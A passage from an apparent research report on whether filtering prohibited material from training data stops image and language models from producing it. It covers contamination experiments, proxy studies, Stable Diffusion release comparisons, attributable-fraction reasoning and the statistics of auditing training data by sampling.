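Adding unsafe pictures to a dataset normally raises both their number and their share. Friedrich and colleagues separated the two by changing the size of the dataset. Two of their models trained on the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, but the one trained on 1 million pictures in total produced unsafe output 26.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.6 per cent for the one trained on 8 million. When the researchers held the share at 1.2 per cent and cut the number from 96,000 to 12,100, the rate hardly changed. The model trained on only 100,000 pictures in total did worse, which they attribute to the lack of variety in such a small set.

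The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. Every model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 pictures at a time, or 25.6 million pictures in all, counting repeats. A model with 1 million pictures was therefore trained on each one about 26 times, and a model with 8 million only about three times. The higher share of unsafe pictures also meant that the model was trained on them about eight times as often.

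To separate the effect of the share of unsafe pictures from the number of times the model saw them, the researchers trained another model at 0.6 per cent contamination for twice as long. By the end, it had processed as many unsafe pictures as the 1.2 per cent model, counting repeats. On a smaller set of prompts, its unsafe rate went from 18.4 per cent at the halfway point to 18.8 at the end, compared with 20.0 for the 1.2 per cent model. This suggests that the share matters more than the number of encounters, but the gap is small and they trained the extra model only once.

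If they are right, knowing that a dataset contains 10,000 prohibited images is of little use to an investigator who doesn't also know the size of the dataset.

### The residual floor

The residual floor is the rate of prohibited output that remains when the measured contamination rate is zero. It was 16.6 per cent here. Friedrich and colleagues tried several changes to find out what caused it.

| Version of the model with no flagged training pictures | Unsafe output |
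|---|---|
| Original | 16.6% |
| Trained only on pictures that all four classifiers called safe | 13.6% |
| Trained on 1.5 million real photographs and other web pictures | 23.1% |
| With three times as many weights | 16.3% |
| With CLIP as the text encoder | 14.7% |
| With SafeCLIP as the text encoder | 9.6% |
| Fine-tuned on about 3,100 safe pictures | 25.3% |

The researchers infer composition by ruling out other explanations. The strictest filter removed another 14.7 per cent of the pictures but lowered the floor by only three points, so they argue that unsafe pictures the filter missed can't be the main cause. Real web pictures raised the floor, so training on generated pictures doesn't explain it. During generation, they also removed a direction in the text encoder's output that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones, but the rate of unsafe pictures didn't fall. They therefore conclude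 that the denoising network can compose unsafe pictures from individually safe ones.

SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained to suppress unsafe meanings in text and images, reduced the remaining rate of unsafe images the most. But the lower rate doesn't show that the ordinary encoder had supplied the missing visual knowledge. SafeCLIP may not pass the unsafe part of the request to the denoising network, which might still be able to draw it.

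The fine-tuning result also makes these rates harder to interpret. After training on a small collection of attractive, safe pictures, the model with no flagged data was about as unsafe as the one that had started with 5 per cent contamination. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes pictures more realistic, so classifiers recognize more of them as unsafe. If so, the unsafe rate that remains after filtering partly reflects how realistic a model's pictures are.

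### Could missed pictures explain the floor?

After LlavaGuard's filter, the clean dataset still contained about 80,000 images (1.0 per cent) that at least two of the other three classifiers flagged as unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues consider this far too few to explain a floor of 13 to 23 per cent. That argument is weak on its own, because a contamination rate of 1.2 per cent added four points in their main experiment.

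The strict filter is better evidence because it removed every picture that any of the four classifiers had flagged. Unsafe output was still 13.6 per cent, and a lot of unsafe pictures would have to have escaped all four classifiers to explain that. Raising contamination from zero to 0.6 per cent increased unsafe output by about 2.7 points, or 4.5 points for each percentage point of contamination. At that rate, it would take roughly 200,000 unsafe pictures, or 3 per cent of the 6.69 million remaining, to produce the full 13.6 per cent. LlavaGuard had found only 96,000 in the entire collection. However, unsafe output may rise faster when contamination is very close to zero, in which case fewer pictures would be enough.

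Classifiers can miss the same unsafe pictures. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared automated moderation tools with human ratings of generated pictures. When the tools flagged a picture they were usually right, but they missed many that people considered harmful. People could check for missed pictures by looking through a random sample of the strictly filtered set. If 3 per cent of the set were unsafe, a sample of 1,000 should contain about 30 unsafe pictures.

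The drop from 16.6 to 13.6 per cent could also be due to chance, so it's uncertain whether the strict filter helped at all. Friedrich and colleagues retrained the model without flagged data, using several random seeds, and its average unsafe rate ranged from 14.5 to 19.3 per cent. These figures are approximate at best, because the first row and first column of the published grid of results are identical, which looks like a copying error. The results for real web pictures and SafeCLIP lie well outside the range.

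### Judging errors and borrowed networks

The classifier that judges the output also makes mistakes. A quarter of the way through training, LlavaGuard flagged 33.5 per cent of the pictures from the model with no flagged data, twice the final rate. The model could barely draw at that point, so it is unlikely to have been better at producing unsafe content. LlavaGuard more probably mistook malformed bodies for injured or naked ones, and some of the final 16.6 per cent may be the same kind of error. The results on harmless prompts don't rule this out, since those prompts seldom call for anything that would look like a wound if drawn badly. But the floor measured with four different classifiers ranged from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent, and it is hard to believe that all four were wrong about nearly everything they flagged.

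The model also used networks that other people had trained on other data. The default text encoder, T5-Gemma, is a language model, and nobody had filtered its training text for this experiment. It may give the denoising network information about which things go together, such as blood and wounds, but it has never processed a picture. If the encoder were the main source of visual knowledge about unsafe content, the floor would probably be higher with CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, but it was slightly lower.

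During training, Friedrich and colleagues also used two image networks, DINOv2 and LPIPS, to measure how closely the model's pictures resembled the training pictures. If these networks had learned features such as skin or blood from unfiltered images, they could have made those features easier for the model to learn. They are unlikely to have helped the model learn what a complete unsafe scene looks like, because they always compared its output with a picture that had passed the filter. Every version of the experiment used these networks, so their contribution is unknown.

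### Combining concepts or crossing a line

Even if the capability comes from the permitted pictures, the model may have slightly extended what they show rather than combined separate concepts, as other models did with colours and shapes. Pictures vary by degree, and a policy decides where "unsafe" begins. A nudity filter leaves in beachwear and bare shoulders, and a model that varies such pictures a little will sometimes produce an unsafe one. Sethi and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale when a model trained on circles of up to 20 pixels could also draw circles of 24.

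The researchers had the model generate 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts. For 57 per cent of the prompts, none of the pictures was unsafe. For 40 per cent, some but not all were unsafe, and for only 2 per cent, all 16 were. This pattern fits the explanation, since pictures close to a boundary would produce it, but so would an ability to combine concepts that works only some of the time.

A researcher could retrain the model without a group of permitted pictures that seems to supply an ingredient, such as beachwear, and compare it with a model retrained without the same number of random pictures. Dai and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study grammar. If removing the chosen group reduced nudity in the model's output much more than the random removal did, that would be direct evidence of recombination. The present case for recombination rests on ruling out other causes.

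### Why nudity responds more than hate

Contamination affected some categories more than others. The table gives each category's share of the 96,000 unsafe training pictures, followed by its share of all the pictures the large models generated.

| Category | Share of unsafe training pictures | Output at 0% contamination | At 1.2% | At 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
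| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

Across the seven datasets, nudity and sexual content closely tracked the contamination rate, while hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship with it. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to learn what a naked body looks like from pictures, but that the text encoder may supply the context that makes a scene hateful. Similarly, filtering a language model's training data removes knowledge of exact facts fairly well but doesn't remove a general willingness to be harmful.

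The evidence for hate and self-harm is thin, however. A rate of 0.23 per cent is 23 pictures out of 10,000, and the original dataset contained only about 190 pictures of self-harm. To reach 9.6 per cent contamination, the researchers added the same number of duplicates in every category, which meant roughly 400 copies of each self-harm picture. The rate rose, but nobody tested the effect of thousands of different examples.

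The way LlavaGuard categorizes images may also hide an effect. In a sample of 4,000 prompts, the model trained on no flagged data produced 68 unsafe pictures (1.7 per cent of the sample) in response to prompts about self-harm. LlavaGuard labelled only about 0.2 per cent of the output as self-harm, so it must have put most of these pictures in another category, probably violence.

### Filtering out children

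Friedrich and colleagues could train on images of adult nudity and count the results. Doing the same with sexual images of children is illegal, so Creţu and colleagues used their stand-in, a child wearing glasses, to test whether removing one part of a combination from the training data prevents a model from generating the combination.

Removing only the illegal images is not enough. Under United States law, such an image shows sexually explicit conduct and involves a person under 18. If a developer deletes only the images that meet both conditions, the data still contain children and adult sexual content, which a model may be able to combine. The developer therefore has to remove all images of children or all sexual content. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit." They note that an earlier project removed all pictures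 of people. Its developers could not get the resulting model to draw anyone, but few users would want such a model.

Removing every picture of a child was difficult. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automated detectors on pictures that people had labelled by hand. The best one combined a long list of words for children with a model that examined each picture and its caption. It caught 93.9 per cent of the labelled pictures with children in them, but it also flagged 35.0 per cent of those without.

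They used this detector on CC3M, a public set of 2,267,817 captioned pictures, and estimated how many children it would leave behind:

- 41.9 per cent of the pictures contain people, which is about 950,000.
- 16.9 per cent of those contain a child, which is about 161,000.
- The detector misses 6.1 per cent of those, which is about 9,800.

The filter deleted about 617,000 pictures, or 27.2 per cent of the dataset, and roughly three-quarters of them contained no child. On a larger set of 34 million pictures with faces, the same detector caught only 87.3 per cent of the children and missed about 519,000.

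Creţu and colleagues then trained models from scratch on the filtered and the unfiltered data, and asked people to rate the generated pictures. The filtered models could still produce a child in glasses, but it was harder to get one, and the children looked at least six years older on average. The researchers concluded that current filters give limited protection when people can use a model only through a company's service, and none when its weights are public. As a side effect, the filtered model trained on the dataset of faces had more trouble drawing playgrounds, presumably because most of the playground pictures had contained children.

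The result is ambiguous evidence about where the capability came from. The filtered models had still trained on pictures of thousands of children whom the detector missed, some of them perhaps wearing glasses. The models may have learned what a child looks like from those pictures and what glasses look like from adults, or they may have made adults look younger. The higher ages are consistent with both explanations.

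Another of their tests avoids the problem of missed examples. They used Sprigatito, a cartoon character that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so the model could not have trained on pictures of it. The model failed to draw the character from its name or from any of 20 written descriptions. The character's design, like a drug's correct dose, is a specific detail that permitted examples don't determine.

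### How far a proxy carries over

Creţu and colleagues point out that their study covers only pictures with faces, mostly of fully dressed people, and that models may handle the real prohibited category differently. They can't check this because doing so would be illegal. The same problem affects any proxy concept for material that researchers aren't allowed to produce.

A proxy is informative to the extent that it shares the features that make the forbidden content easy or hard to produce by recombination. Glasses are easy to recombine with new faces because they appear on all sorts of faces and leave most of the face unchanged.

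Success with an easy proxy therefore disproves the general claim that a model can't produce a combination missing from its data, but it doesn't show how often a model would produce a harder one. Failure would be better evidence about harder combinations, because a model that couldn't put glasses on a child after filtering would probably fail at those too. Researchers could learn more by testing several proxies of increasing difficulty and measuring how quickly success declines.

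The number of attempts a proxy takes shouldn't be applied to illegal material, and neither should the percentage of unsafe images in the study by Friedrich and colleagues. They state that their rates are not evidence of whether any model generates illegal content.

### What the Stable Diffusion releases add

Successive versions of Stable Diffusion look like a natural experiment. The developers trained version 1.5 on unfiltered web pictures and filtered adult content out of the data for the 2.x versions. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave three versions the same 1,334 prompts, most likely to elicit sexual content, and generated ten pictures per prompt with each version. A classifier flagged 20.9 per cent of the pictures from version 1.5, 14.4 per cent from version 2.1 and 11.3 per cent from the later XL.

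The fall from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.1 is about what you'd expect from the controlled experiments, and as in those experiments, much of the ability remained. But Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* introduced a new text encoder along with the filter. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, replacing T5-Gemma with ordinary CLIP lowered the unsafe rate by about two points, half as much as removing all the flagged pictures did, so a new encoder could account for a good part of such a difference.

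An observer could easily mistake the loss of celebrities in version 2.0 for a result of filtering. Fortune (2022) reported that Stability AI had made both celebrities and explicit content harder to generate. But according to The Decoder, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed the missing celebrities to the change of encoder. OpenAI had trained the old encoder on an undisclosed dataset with many celebrities, and the new encoder's training data lacked them.

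The filter also removed much more than adult content. A description of the model hosted by Microsoft describes the filter's threshold as conservative. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the filter drastically reduced the number of people in the data, which made people harder to generate. For version 2.1, the company loosened the filter and trained the model further on more data. A model that is bad at drawing people will also be bad at drawing naked people, so part of the improvement in version 2.0 may have come from the loss of permitted pictures of people.

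*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) reports that between versions 1.4 and 2.0, inappropriate output on sexual prompts fell from 35 to 29 per cent, while the rate across all unsafe categories went from 39 to 40 per cent. Since the filter targeted only sexual content, this is some evidence that the filter, rather than a general change in the model, caused the drop. However, the classifiers had a false-positive rate of roughly 10 per cent overall.

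The same comparison included harmless prompts made up of a nationality or country and the word "body". Version 1.4 produced explicit nudity 36 per cent of the time, and version 2.0 did so 12 per cent of the time. But in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, contamination had no effect on harmless prompts. Perhaps the web captions used to train Stable Diffusion more often attach innocent words to explicit pictures. In the training data for version 1.4, over 90 per cent of the pictures most closely related to "Japanese body" were explicit. A developer therefore can't assume that contamination affects only users who ask for unsafe content.

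In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied what people do with the models by counting fine-tuned versions on a popular model-sharing site. The last row of the table is calculated from the ratios they report.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | 2.x | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions tagged as explicit | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Explicit versions for each other version | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
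| Other versions | About 75,700 | About 930 | About 27,600 |

The number of explicit versions fell by a factor of about 200 between 1.x and 2.x, but the number of other versions fell by a factor of about 80, so most of the decline reflects the general unpopularity of 2.x. People may have avoided it partly because it was weak at explicit content and had trouble with people and celebrities. The ratio of explicit to other versions is a fairer measure of the effect of filtering, and it fell by a little more than half. Kamachee and colleagues caution that changes in architecture and users' preferences may have contributed.

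The two studies also suggest opposite conclusions about XL's training data. XL produced the fewest unsafe pictures in Wu and colleagues' test, and they speculate that Stability AI had filtered its data. Kamachee and colleagues found that XL has the highest ratio of explicit versions, and they think the company had gone back to training on explicit content. But XL's denoising network is also about three times as large as its predecessors', and people can fine-tune a better model more successfully for any purpose. Stability AI has not disclosed what XL trained on, so we can't tell from its output or its popularity which group is right.

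## How likely is it that direct examples caused one output?

Someone with one unsafe picture from a model may want to know whether the model would have made it without direct examples. Rates across thousands of pictures give a rough starting probability, which evidence about that picture can raise or lower.

### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists face the same problem when someone exposed to radiation develops leukaemia, which also occurs in people who were never exposed. They compare how often the disease occurs in each group and calculate the attributable fraction:

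attributable fraction = (rate with exposure − rate without) / rate with exposure

In the image experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, 20.6 per cent of outputs were unsafe when 1.2 per cent of the training pictures were flagged, compared with 16.6 per cent when none were. The attributable fraction is 4.0/20.6, or about 19 per cent. When 9.6 per cent of the pictures were flagged, 26.4 per cent of outputs were unsafe, so the fraction is 9.8/26.4, or about 37 per cent. The fractions are this report's own calculation from the published rates.

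The fraction varies a lot with the comparison. All the rows below compare 1.2 per cent contamination with none.

| Unsafe output counted | With flagged pictures | Without | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 20.6% | 16.6% | 19% |
| Nudity only | 4.54% | 2.71% | 40% |
| Violence only | 5.47% | 4.98% | 9% |
| All, harmless prompts only | 0.9% | 1.2% | None |
| All, with SafeCLIP as the text encoder | 13.0% | 9.6% | 26% |
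| All, after fine-tuning on safe pictures | 26.6% | 25.3% | 5% |

Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, advises choosing a comparison group that resembles the individual case in exposure and other risk factors. For a naked figure from a fine-tuned model, 19 per cent would be the wrong starting point. The 40 per cent for nudity would also be wrong, because it comes from models before fine-tuning.

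Chance in training adds more uncertainty. Repeating the main comparison with another random seed gave similar fractions, 21 and 39 per cent. But in a larger set of reruns, the models without flagged pictures averaged between 14.5 and 19.3 per cent unsafe output, depending on the seed, while those with 1.2 per cent contamination averaged about 21.8. That puts the fraction anywhere from 11 to 33 per cent. (The range is rough, because these are the results with the probable copying error.)

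### When the fraction is a probability

The probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both did occur. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show what the two rates reveal about it. If r₁ is the rate with exposure and r₀ the rate without, and nothing else differs between the groups, then

(r₁ − r₀)/r₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀)/r₁

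The lower limit is zero if r₀ is larger than r₁. For the image experiment, the limits are 0.19 and 1.

The range is so wide because the overall rates don't determine how many prompts produce unsafe pictures from both models. Suppose both models receive the same 1,000 prompts, and the contaminated model produces 206 unsafe pictures and the clean one 166. If the 166 prompts that produced the clean model's unsafe pictures are all among the contaminated model's 206, only the other 40 pictures, or 19 per cent of the 206, needed the direct examples. If the two sets of prompts don't overlap at all, all 206 pictures needed the direct examples, which also prevented 166 others.

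The attributable fraction equals the probability of necessity if exposure never prevents the outcome. Here, that means the direct examples never cause a prompt to give a safe picture, which nobody has shown. Output classified as hate fell from 57 to 45 pictures in 10,000 when the flagged pictures were added, although a difference that small could easily be chance.

The assumption is almost certainly false for single pictures. The clean model produced both safe and unsafe pictures for 40 per cent of repeated prompts, so any change to the training data, even removing some landscapes, would probably turn some of these pictures from safe to unsafe and others from unsafe to safe. It makes more sense to ask how the direct examples changed the rate of unsafe pictures for the disputed prompt, and to compare that change with the effect of removing random pictures.

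Rates for particular kinds of prompt can also reveal effects that an average hides. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give an example with two equally large groups. Exposure raises the rate from 10 to 40 per cent in the first group and lowers it from 80 to 10 per cent in the second, so the overall rate falls from 45 to 25 per cent. Among 1,000 exposed cases, 500 from each group, the outcome occurs 200 times in the first group and 50 times in the second. At least 150 of the 200 would not have occurred without exposure. These make up at least 60 per cent of all 250 outcomes, even though the attributable fraction calculated from the overall rates is negative.

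The limits also require that nothing else differs between the groups. Tian and Pearl show why with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomized trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, an attributable fraction of 12.5 per cent. Outside the trial, patients choose whether to take the drug, and the figures imply that everyone who would have died anyway avoided it. The drug therefore caused every death among those who took it. Comparisons between released models, such as the versions of Stable Diffusion, have a similar weakness because the models may differ in more than the direct examples they were trained on.

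### Causes that leave no excess

Greenland and Robins (1988) raise a more basic objection in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*. They imagine soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, 24 of whom develop leukaemia within 20 years, when 18 would have done so without the exposure. The attributable fraction is 6/24, or 25 per cent. The radiation may have caused six cases and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have contributed to all 24 by making each occur five years early, if six of them would otherwise have occurred just after the 20 years. The numbers of cases can't distinguish these possibilities, and a larger study with the same kind of data wouldn't help.

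Greenland and Robins call a case "excess" if it would not have occurred during the period without the exposure, and "etiologic" if the exposure contributed to it. The attributable fraction counts only excess cases. In another of their examples, a machine-gun bullet kills a soldier ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death, even though the shell would have killed him anyway.

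The same can happen in training. The forum posts in the earlier example have an attributable fraction of zero because the textbooks would have been enough, but the model may still have learned the dangerous instructions from the posts. After that, its errors on the subject would have been small, so it might have learned little more from the textbooks.

Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, show that such cases become more common when the components of the alternative causes become more common. Suppose an exposed person falls ill if they have factor 1, or if they have both factors 2 and 3. If each factor is independently present in 40 per cent of people, 6.4 per cent have both causes. If factor 2 rises to 60 per cent, 9.6 per cent have both. By the same logic, the attributable fraction is likely to miss the most when the components a model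 could recombine are common in the permitted data.

The blog Schachtman Law accepts that such objections may be true but argues that the burden of proof stays with whoever asserts causation. It adds that researchers can study the relevant subgroup when they have serious evidence that the effect is uneven. Studying subgroups works for the two kinds of prompt in the example from Zhang, Wang and Miao, but not for a model that had two sufficient sources, because the rates would look the same in every subgroup.

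How much the objection matters depends on the question. Excess cases are the right ones to count when asking whether the model would have produced the output without the direct examples, but the fraction is only a minimum when asking whether the examples contributed. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, treats such figures the same way and recommends weighing them alongside all the other evidence.

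Attribution methods can help a little with the second question. TracIn follows the actual training updates, so it could give the forum posts a high score despite the textbooks, but that score is not a probability.

### Evidence about the particular output

Dawid, Murtas and Musio (2014) call the step from general rates to one case the "group-to-individual" issue in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*. One way to take that step is to use a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding a piece of evidence if the output needed direct examples, divided by the probability of finding it if the output did not. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds that the output needed direct examples.

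Suppose the model with 1.2 per cent contamination produced an unsafe picture. If we treat the attributable fraction as a probability, the starting odds that direct examples caused it are 4.0 to 16.6, or 0.24. The percentages in the next table are invented to illustrate the method, since nobody has measured them.

| Evidence | How often it occurs if the output needed direct examples | If it did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability so far |
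|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 19% |
| A distinctive detail also appears in a prohibited training picture | 20% | 4% | 5 | 55% |
| Influence is concentrated on a few prohibited examples | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 64% |
| Every model retrained without the examples rarely gives an unsafe picture for this prompt | 80% | 10% | 8 | 94% |

A ratio of 5 can be reasonable even when the image has a distinctive detail, such as an unusual tattoo, because the question is about any unsafe image. The ratio for this exact image would be far higher. Höfler mentions ballistic evidence as a rare case in which a single observation can establish a cause, because investigators can match a bullet in a body to a particular gun. The tattoo similarly shows that the model drew on a particular training picture, but it doesn't show that the model needed that picture to produce something unsafe. Without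 it, the model might have drawn an equally unsafe picture with no tattoo.

Concentrated influence has a ratio close to 1 because many other things could explain it. The retraining result affects the final probability most, and it can raise or lower it. If the retrained models had often produced unsafe pictures for the prompt, the ratio would have been 20/90, or 0.22, and the final probability 29 per cent.

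Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds independent information. One training picture that the model nearly copied could explain both the tattoo and the concentrated influence. In that case, the influence adds nothing and the final figure is 91 per cent. An investigator who starts with the attributable fraction for this particular prompt has already used the retraining result and can't count it again.

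How someone found the picture matters even more. Suppose a claimant generates 1,000 unsafe pictures and presents one with a matching tattoo. If 4 per cent of pictures that don't need direct examples have a match like this, about 40 would match even if none of the 1,000 needed them, so the match is almost no evidence of direct examples. Both sides should record every prompt and output, including those that don't help their case.

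### What each level of access allows

In the table, each level adds to the ones above it.

| Access | What the investigator can add | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Repeated prompts, completion tests and searches of public collections | The model probably trained on a particular text if it recites a long, unpredictable passage. The attributable fraction remains unknown. |
| Weights | Controlled generation without the company's prompts, web search or output filters, and tests of internal activity | The ability is in the model itself. Which data it came from remains uncertain. |
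| Training data | Searches for direct examples, and attribution scores | Whether direct exposure occurred, and which examples the current model seems to depend on. |
| Retraining | Rates for models trained with and without the examples | The attributable fraction, both overall and for the disputed prompt, and limits on the probability of necessity. |

Someone who has only the outputs could use an attributable fraction from a published experiment, but it would be a weak guide, since fine-tuning alone cut the fraction from 19 to 5 per cent in the image experiment. For someone who also has the training data, a thorough search that finds no direct examples is more useful than any fraction.

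Retraining a small image model can be cheap. The 21 training runs in the main part of Friedrich and colleagues' study took about 2,600 processor-hours, or roughly 120 each. At $2 an hour, that is about $250 per run, compared with the $60 million estimated earlier for a large language model. For a small image model, an outsider's main obstacle is more likely to be getting the data. Friedrich and colleagues have released their models, and the pictures those models generated, to researchers, who could use them to check prompt by prompt whether contamination ever lowers the rate of unsafe output.

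### When training records are missing

Without records of the training data, a claimant can't show that it contained direct examples, or remove them and retrain, and the developer can't show that it contained none. The developer could train a new model on a reconstructed dataset, but the result would be weak evidence about the original model if the reconstruction left out the disputed material. Calculating exact influence scores with MAGIC also requires records of the order of the data and the random choices made in training.

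Records can disappear without anyone deleting them, because many image datasets are only lists of web links. The fine-tuning set that Friedrich and colleagues used was supposed to contain 3,350 images, but by May 2026 only 3,097 of the links worked.

How much a gap in the records matters depends on what is missing. If the data contained 500 direct examples and a random half of the records survives, a good search of that half would almost certainly find some of them. A search for one disputed picture would miss it half the time. But if the missing half is one whole source, such as a forum or a fine-tuning set, even a careful search of the surviving records may find no trace of what was in it.

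## What may a developer claim after filtering its data?

After filtering its training data, a developer might make any of four claims. People often run them together, although each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can be false even if the claim above it is true |
|---|---|---|
| We applied a filter | Records of the filter, its threshold, the datasets it covered and what it removed | – |
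| The data contain no prohibited examples | An audit of everything that remained | The filter missed some examples, or never covered some of the data |
| The model cannot produce the category | Determined attempts to get the content out, including fine-tuning and long reasoning | The model recombines permitted examples |
| Any prohibited output must be recombination | Proof that the data were clean, and that no other route supplied the content | The content came from the prompt, a web search or somebody's later fine-tuning |

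If someone gets prohibited content out of a model after its developer filtered the data, that is a reason to doubt the filter, though it is also when developers are most tempted to blame recombination. Suppose a developer was 90 per cent sure that its data were clean, and the model then gives a working recipe with obscure details. If a model with clean data would do this in 1 test out of 100, and a model with leftover examples in 20 out of 100 (invented numbers), the chance that examples remained rises from 10 per cent to about 69 per cent, so the filter probably missed something.

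Published safety tests are also weak evidence that a model cannot produce a category of content. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a language model with 501 billion weights that anyone can download. Beam refused harmful requests, or steered the conversation elsewhere, 88.9 per cent of the time. That rate doesn't measure what Beam is able to produce, and people who have the weights can try to remove the refusals by fine-tuning. For sexual abuse of children, the law limited Reflection AI to testing certain kinds of text, so its tests can't show that Beam lacks the capabilities it wasn't allowed to test.

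### How much a clean sample proves

Nobody can read a billion documents, but an auditor can read a random sample of them. If a share p of the documents is prohibited, the probability that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. For large samples it is very nearly

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If an auditor reads 10,000 documents and finds nothing, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which still allows 300,000 prohibited documents in a billion.

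Real collections can be much larger. Reflection AI started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion documents after removing exact duplicates, though later filters removed many more.

| Documents read, none prohibited | Could remain in 1 billion | Could remain in 97 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 29 million |
| 1 million | 3,000 | 290,000 |
| 100 million | 30 | 2,900 |

An auditor would have to read 950 million of a billion documents to be 95 per cent sure of finding a single prohibited one among them. Sampling can therefore hardly ever support the claim that a dataset contains "no prohibited examples". It can put an upper bound on their number, though the true number may be far below that bound, or zero.

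The sample should also reflect how often the model trained on each document. Beam trained on its scientific and technical text 2.11 times on average, but on its non-English web text only 0.71 times. An audit that counts every document once would understate the weight of a prohibited passage in a chemistry paper.

Auditors can find more prohibited text by searching where it is likely to be. Suppose 10 million of a billion documents deal with subjects close to the prohibited one, and 20,000 of these are prohibited. A random sample of 10,000 documents from the whole collection would probably contain none of them, but a sample of the same size from the related subjects should contain about 20. Auditors still need a large sample of the remaining documents, because the limit they can put on the amount of prohibited text there depends on how many of those documents have been read.

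Reflection AI used a similar method to find pages on which its text-recognition software had got stuck repeating itself. Such pages are rare, so the team oversampled suspicious ones and corrected for this when calculating the totals. This let it report that its detector caught 92.0 per cent of the faulty pages and wrongly flagged 0.06 per cent of the clean ones. It gives no such figures for its sexual-content filter, although the same method would work.

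### When the auditor shares the filter's blind spots

The 3/n rule holds only if the auditor recognizes every prohibited document in the sample. If the auditor recognizes only a share s of them, the bound rises to 3/(n × s). For example, if s is 0.5 and the auditor finds no prohibited documents in a sample of 10,000, there could still be up to 600,000 in a billion.

The right value of s is the auditor's success rate on documents that got past the filter, which may be much lower than on prohibited documents in general. Suppose a billion documents included a million prohibited ones and the filter caught 94 per cent, leaving 60,000. Running the same detector again at the same threshold will flag none of the 60,000, even if it checks the whole collection. A different detector might catch 90 per cent of prohibited documents overall but only 20 per cent of these, perhaps because both detectors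 rely on the same technical terms. A clean sample of 10,000 would then allow 1.5 million prohibited documents, more than there were before filtering. (These numbers are invented.)

Human readers can also miss examples, such as those written in slang or a language they don't know. A developer can measure s by taking known examples that the filter missed, mixing them into the sampled documents, and counting how many the readers find.

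The checks on Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge show how easily a developer can measure the wrong thing. Anthropic gives an F1 score of 0.94 for the small classifier that scanned the whole collection. (A larger one scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run on everything.) F1 combines filter recall, R, with precision, P, which is the share of flagged documents that are truly prohibited:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

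With perfect precision, a score of 0.94 would mean a recall of 89 per cent, so the classifier could have missed one in nine of the prohibited test documents. The researchers also read samples of the flagged documents and confirmed that these contained the intended kind of information. This checked the filter's precision, but they would have had to read unflagged documents to learn what it missed.

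### Data that the filter never touched

A developer may filter its web data thoroughly and then add prohibited content from another source. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure that European Union law requires, lists synthetic data from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and from specialized internal and third-party models. If an older model learned something from prohibited examples, it can write new text on the same subject. A newer model that trains on this text has been directly exposed, even though no human wrote it and no web filter could have caught it. The developer has to filter the synthetic text as well.

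Safety training can also put prohibited content back into a model's training data. Reflection AI trained Beam on some conversations whose earlier turns broke its policy, so that the model would learn to recover and refuse. The training rewarded only the final, safe turn. A developer that says its data contain no prohibited examples should state whether it counts such unsafe turns as exposure, since definitions can differ.

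Ready-made components, such as a frozen text encoder, are a third route. Only their makers can supply evidence about the data behind them.

### What developers publish

System cards and model cards, which developers publish alongside new models, tend to describe filtering in a sentence or two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data as "filtered through our data processing pipeline, including to reduce personal information", and names no other category of filtered content. For the older GPT-4o, OpenAI listed filters for child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and weapons of mass destruction, and warned that filtering pretraining data cannot by itself deal with harms that depend on context.

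For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", a description that doesn't specify what the classifiers were meant to detect. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists pornographic content, violent content and material that violates child abuse laws as filtering targets. But Google filters "on a case-by-case basis", so a reader can't tell which datasets the filters covered.

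Reflection AI says it removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from Beam's pretraining data, and that future filtering "will include tailored proactive detection for individual harms". This suggests that Beam had no dedicated filter for subjects such as biological weapons. If so, we can't assume that Beam's knowledge of those subjects came from recombination rather than direct examples.

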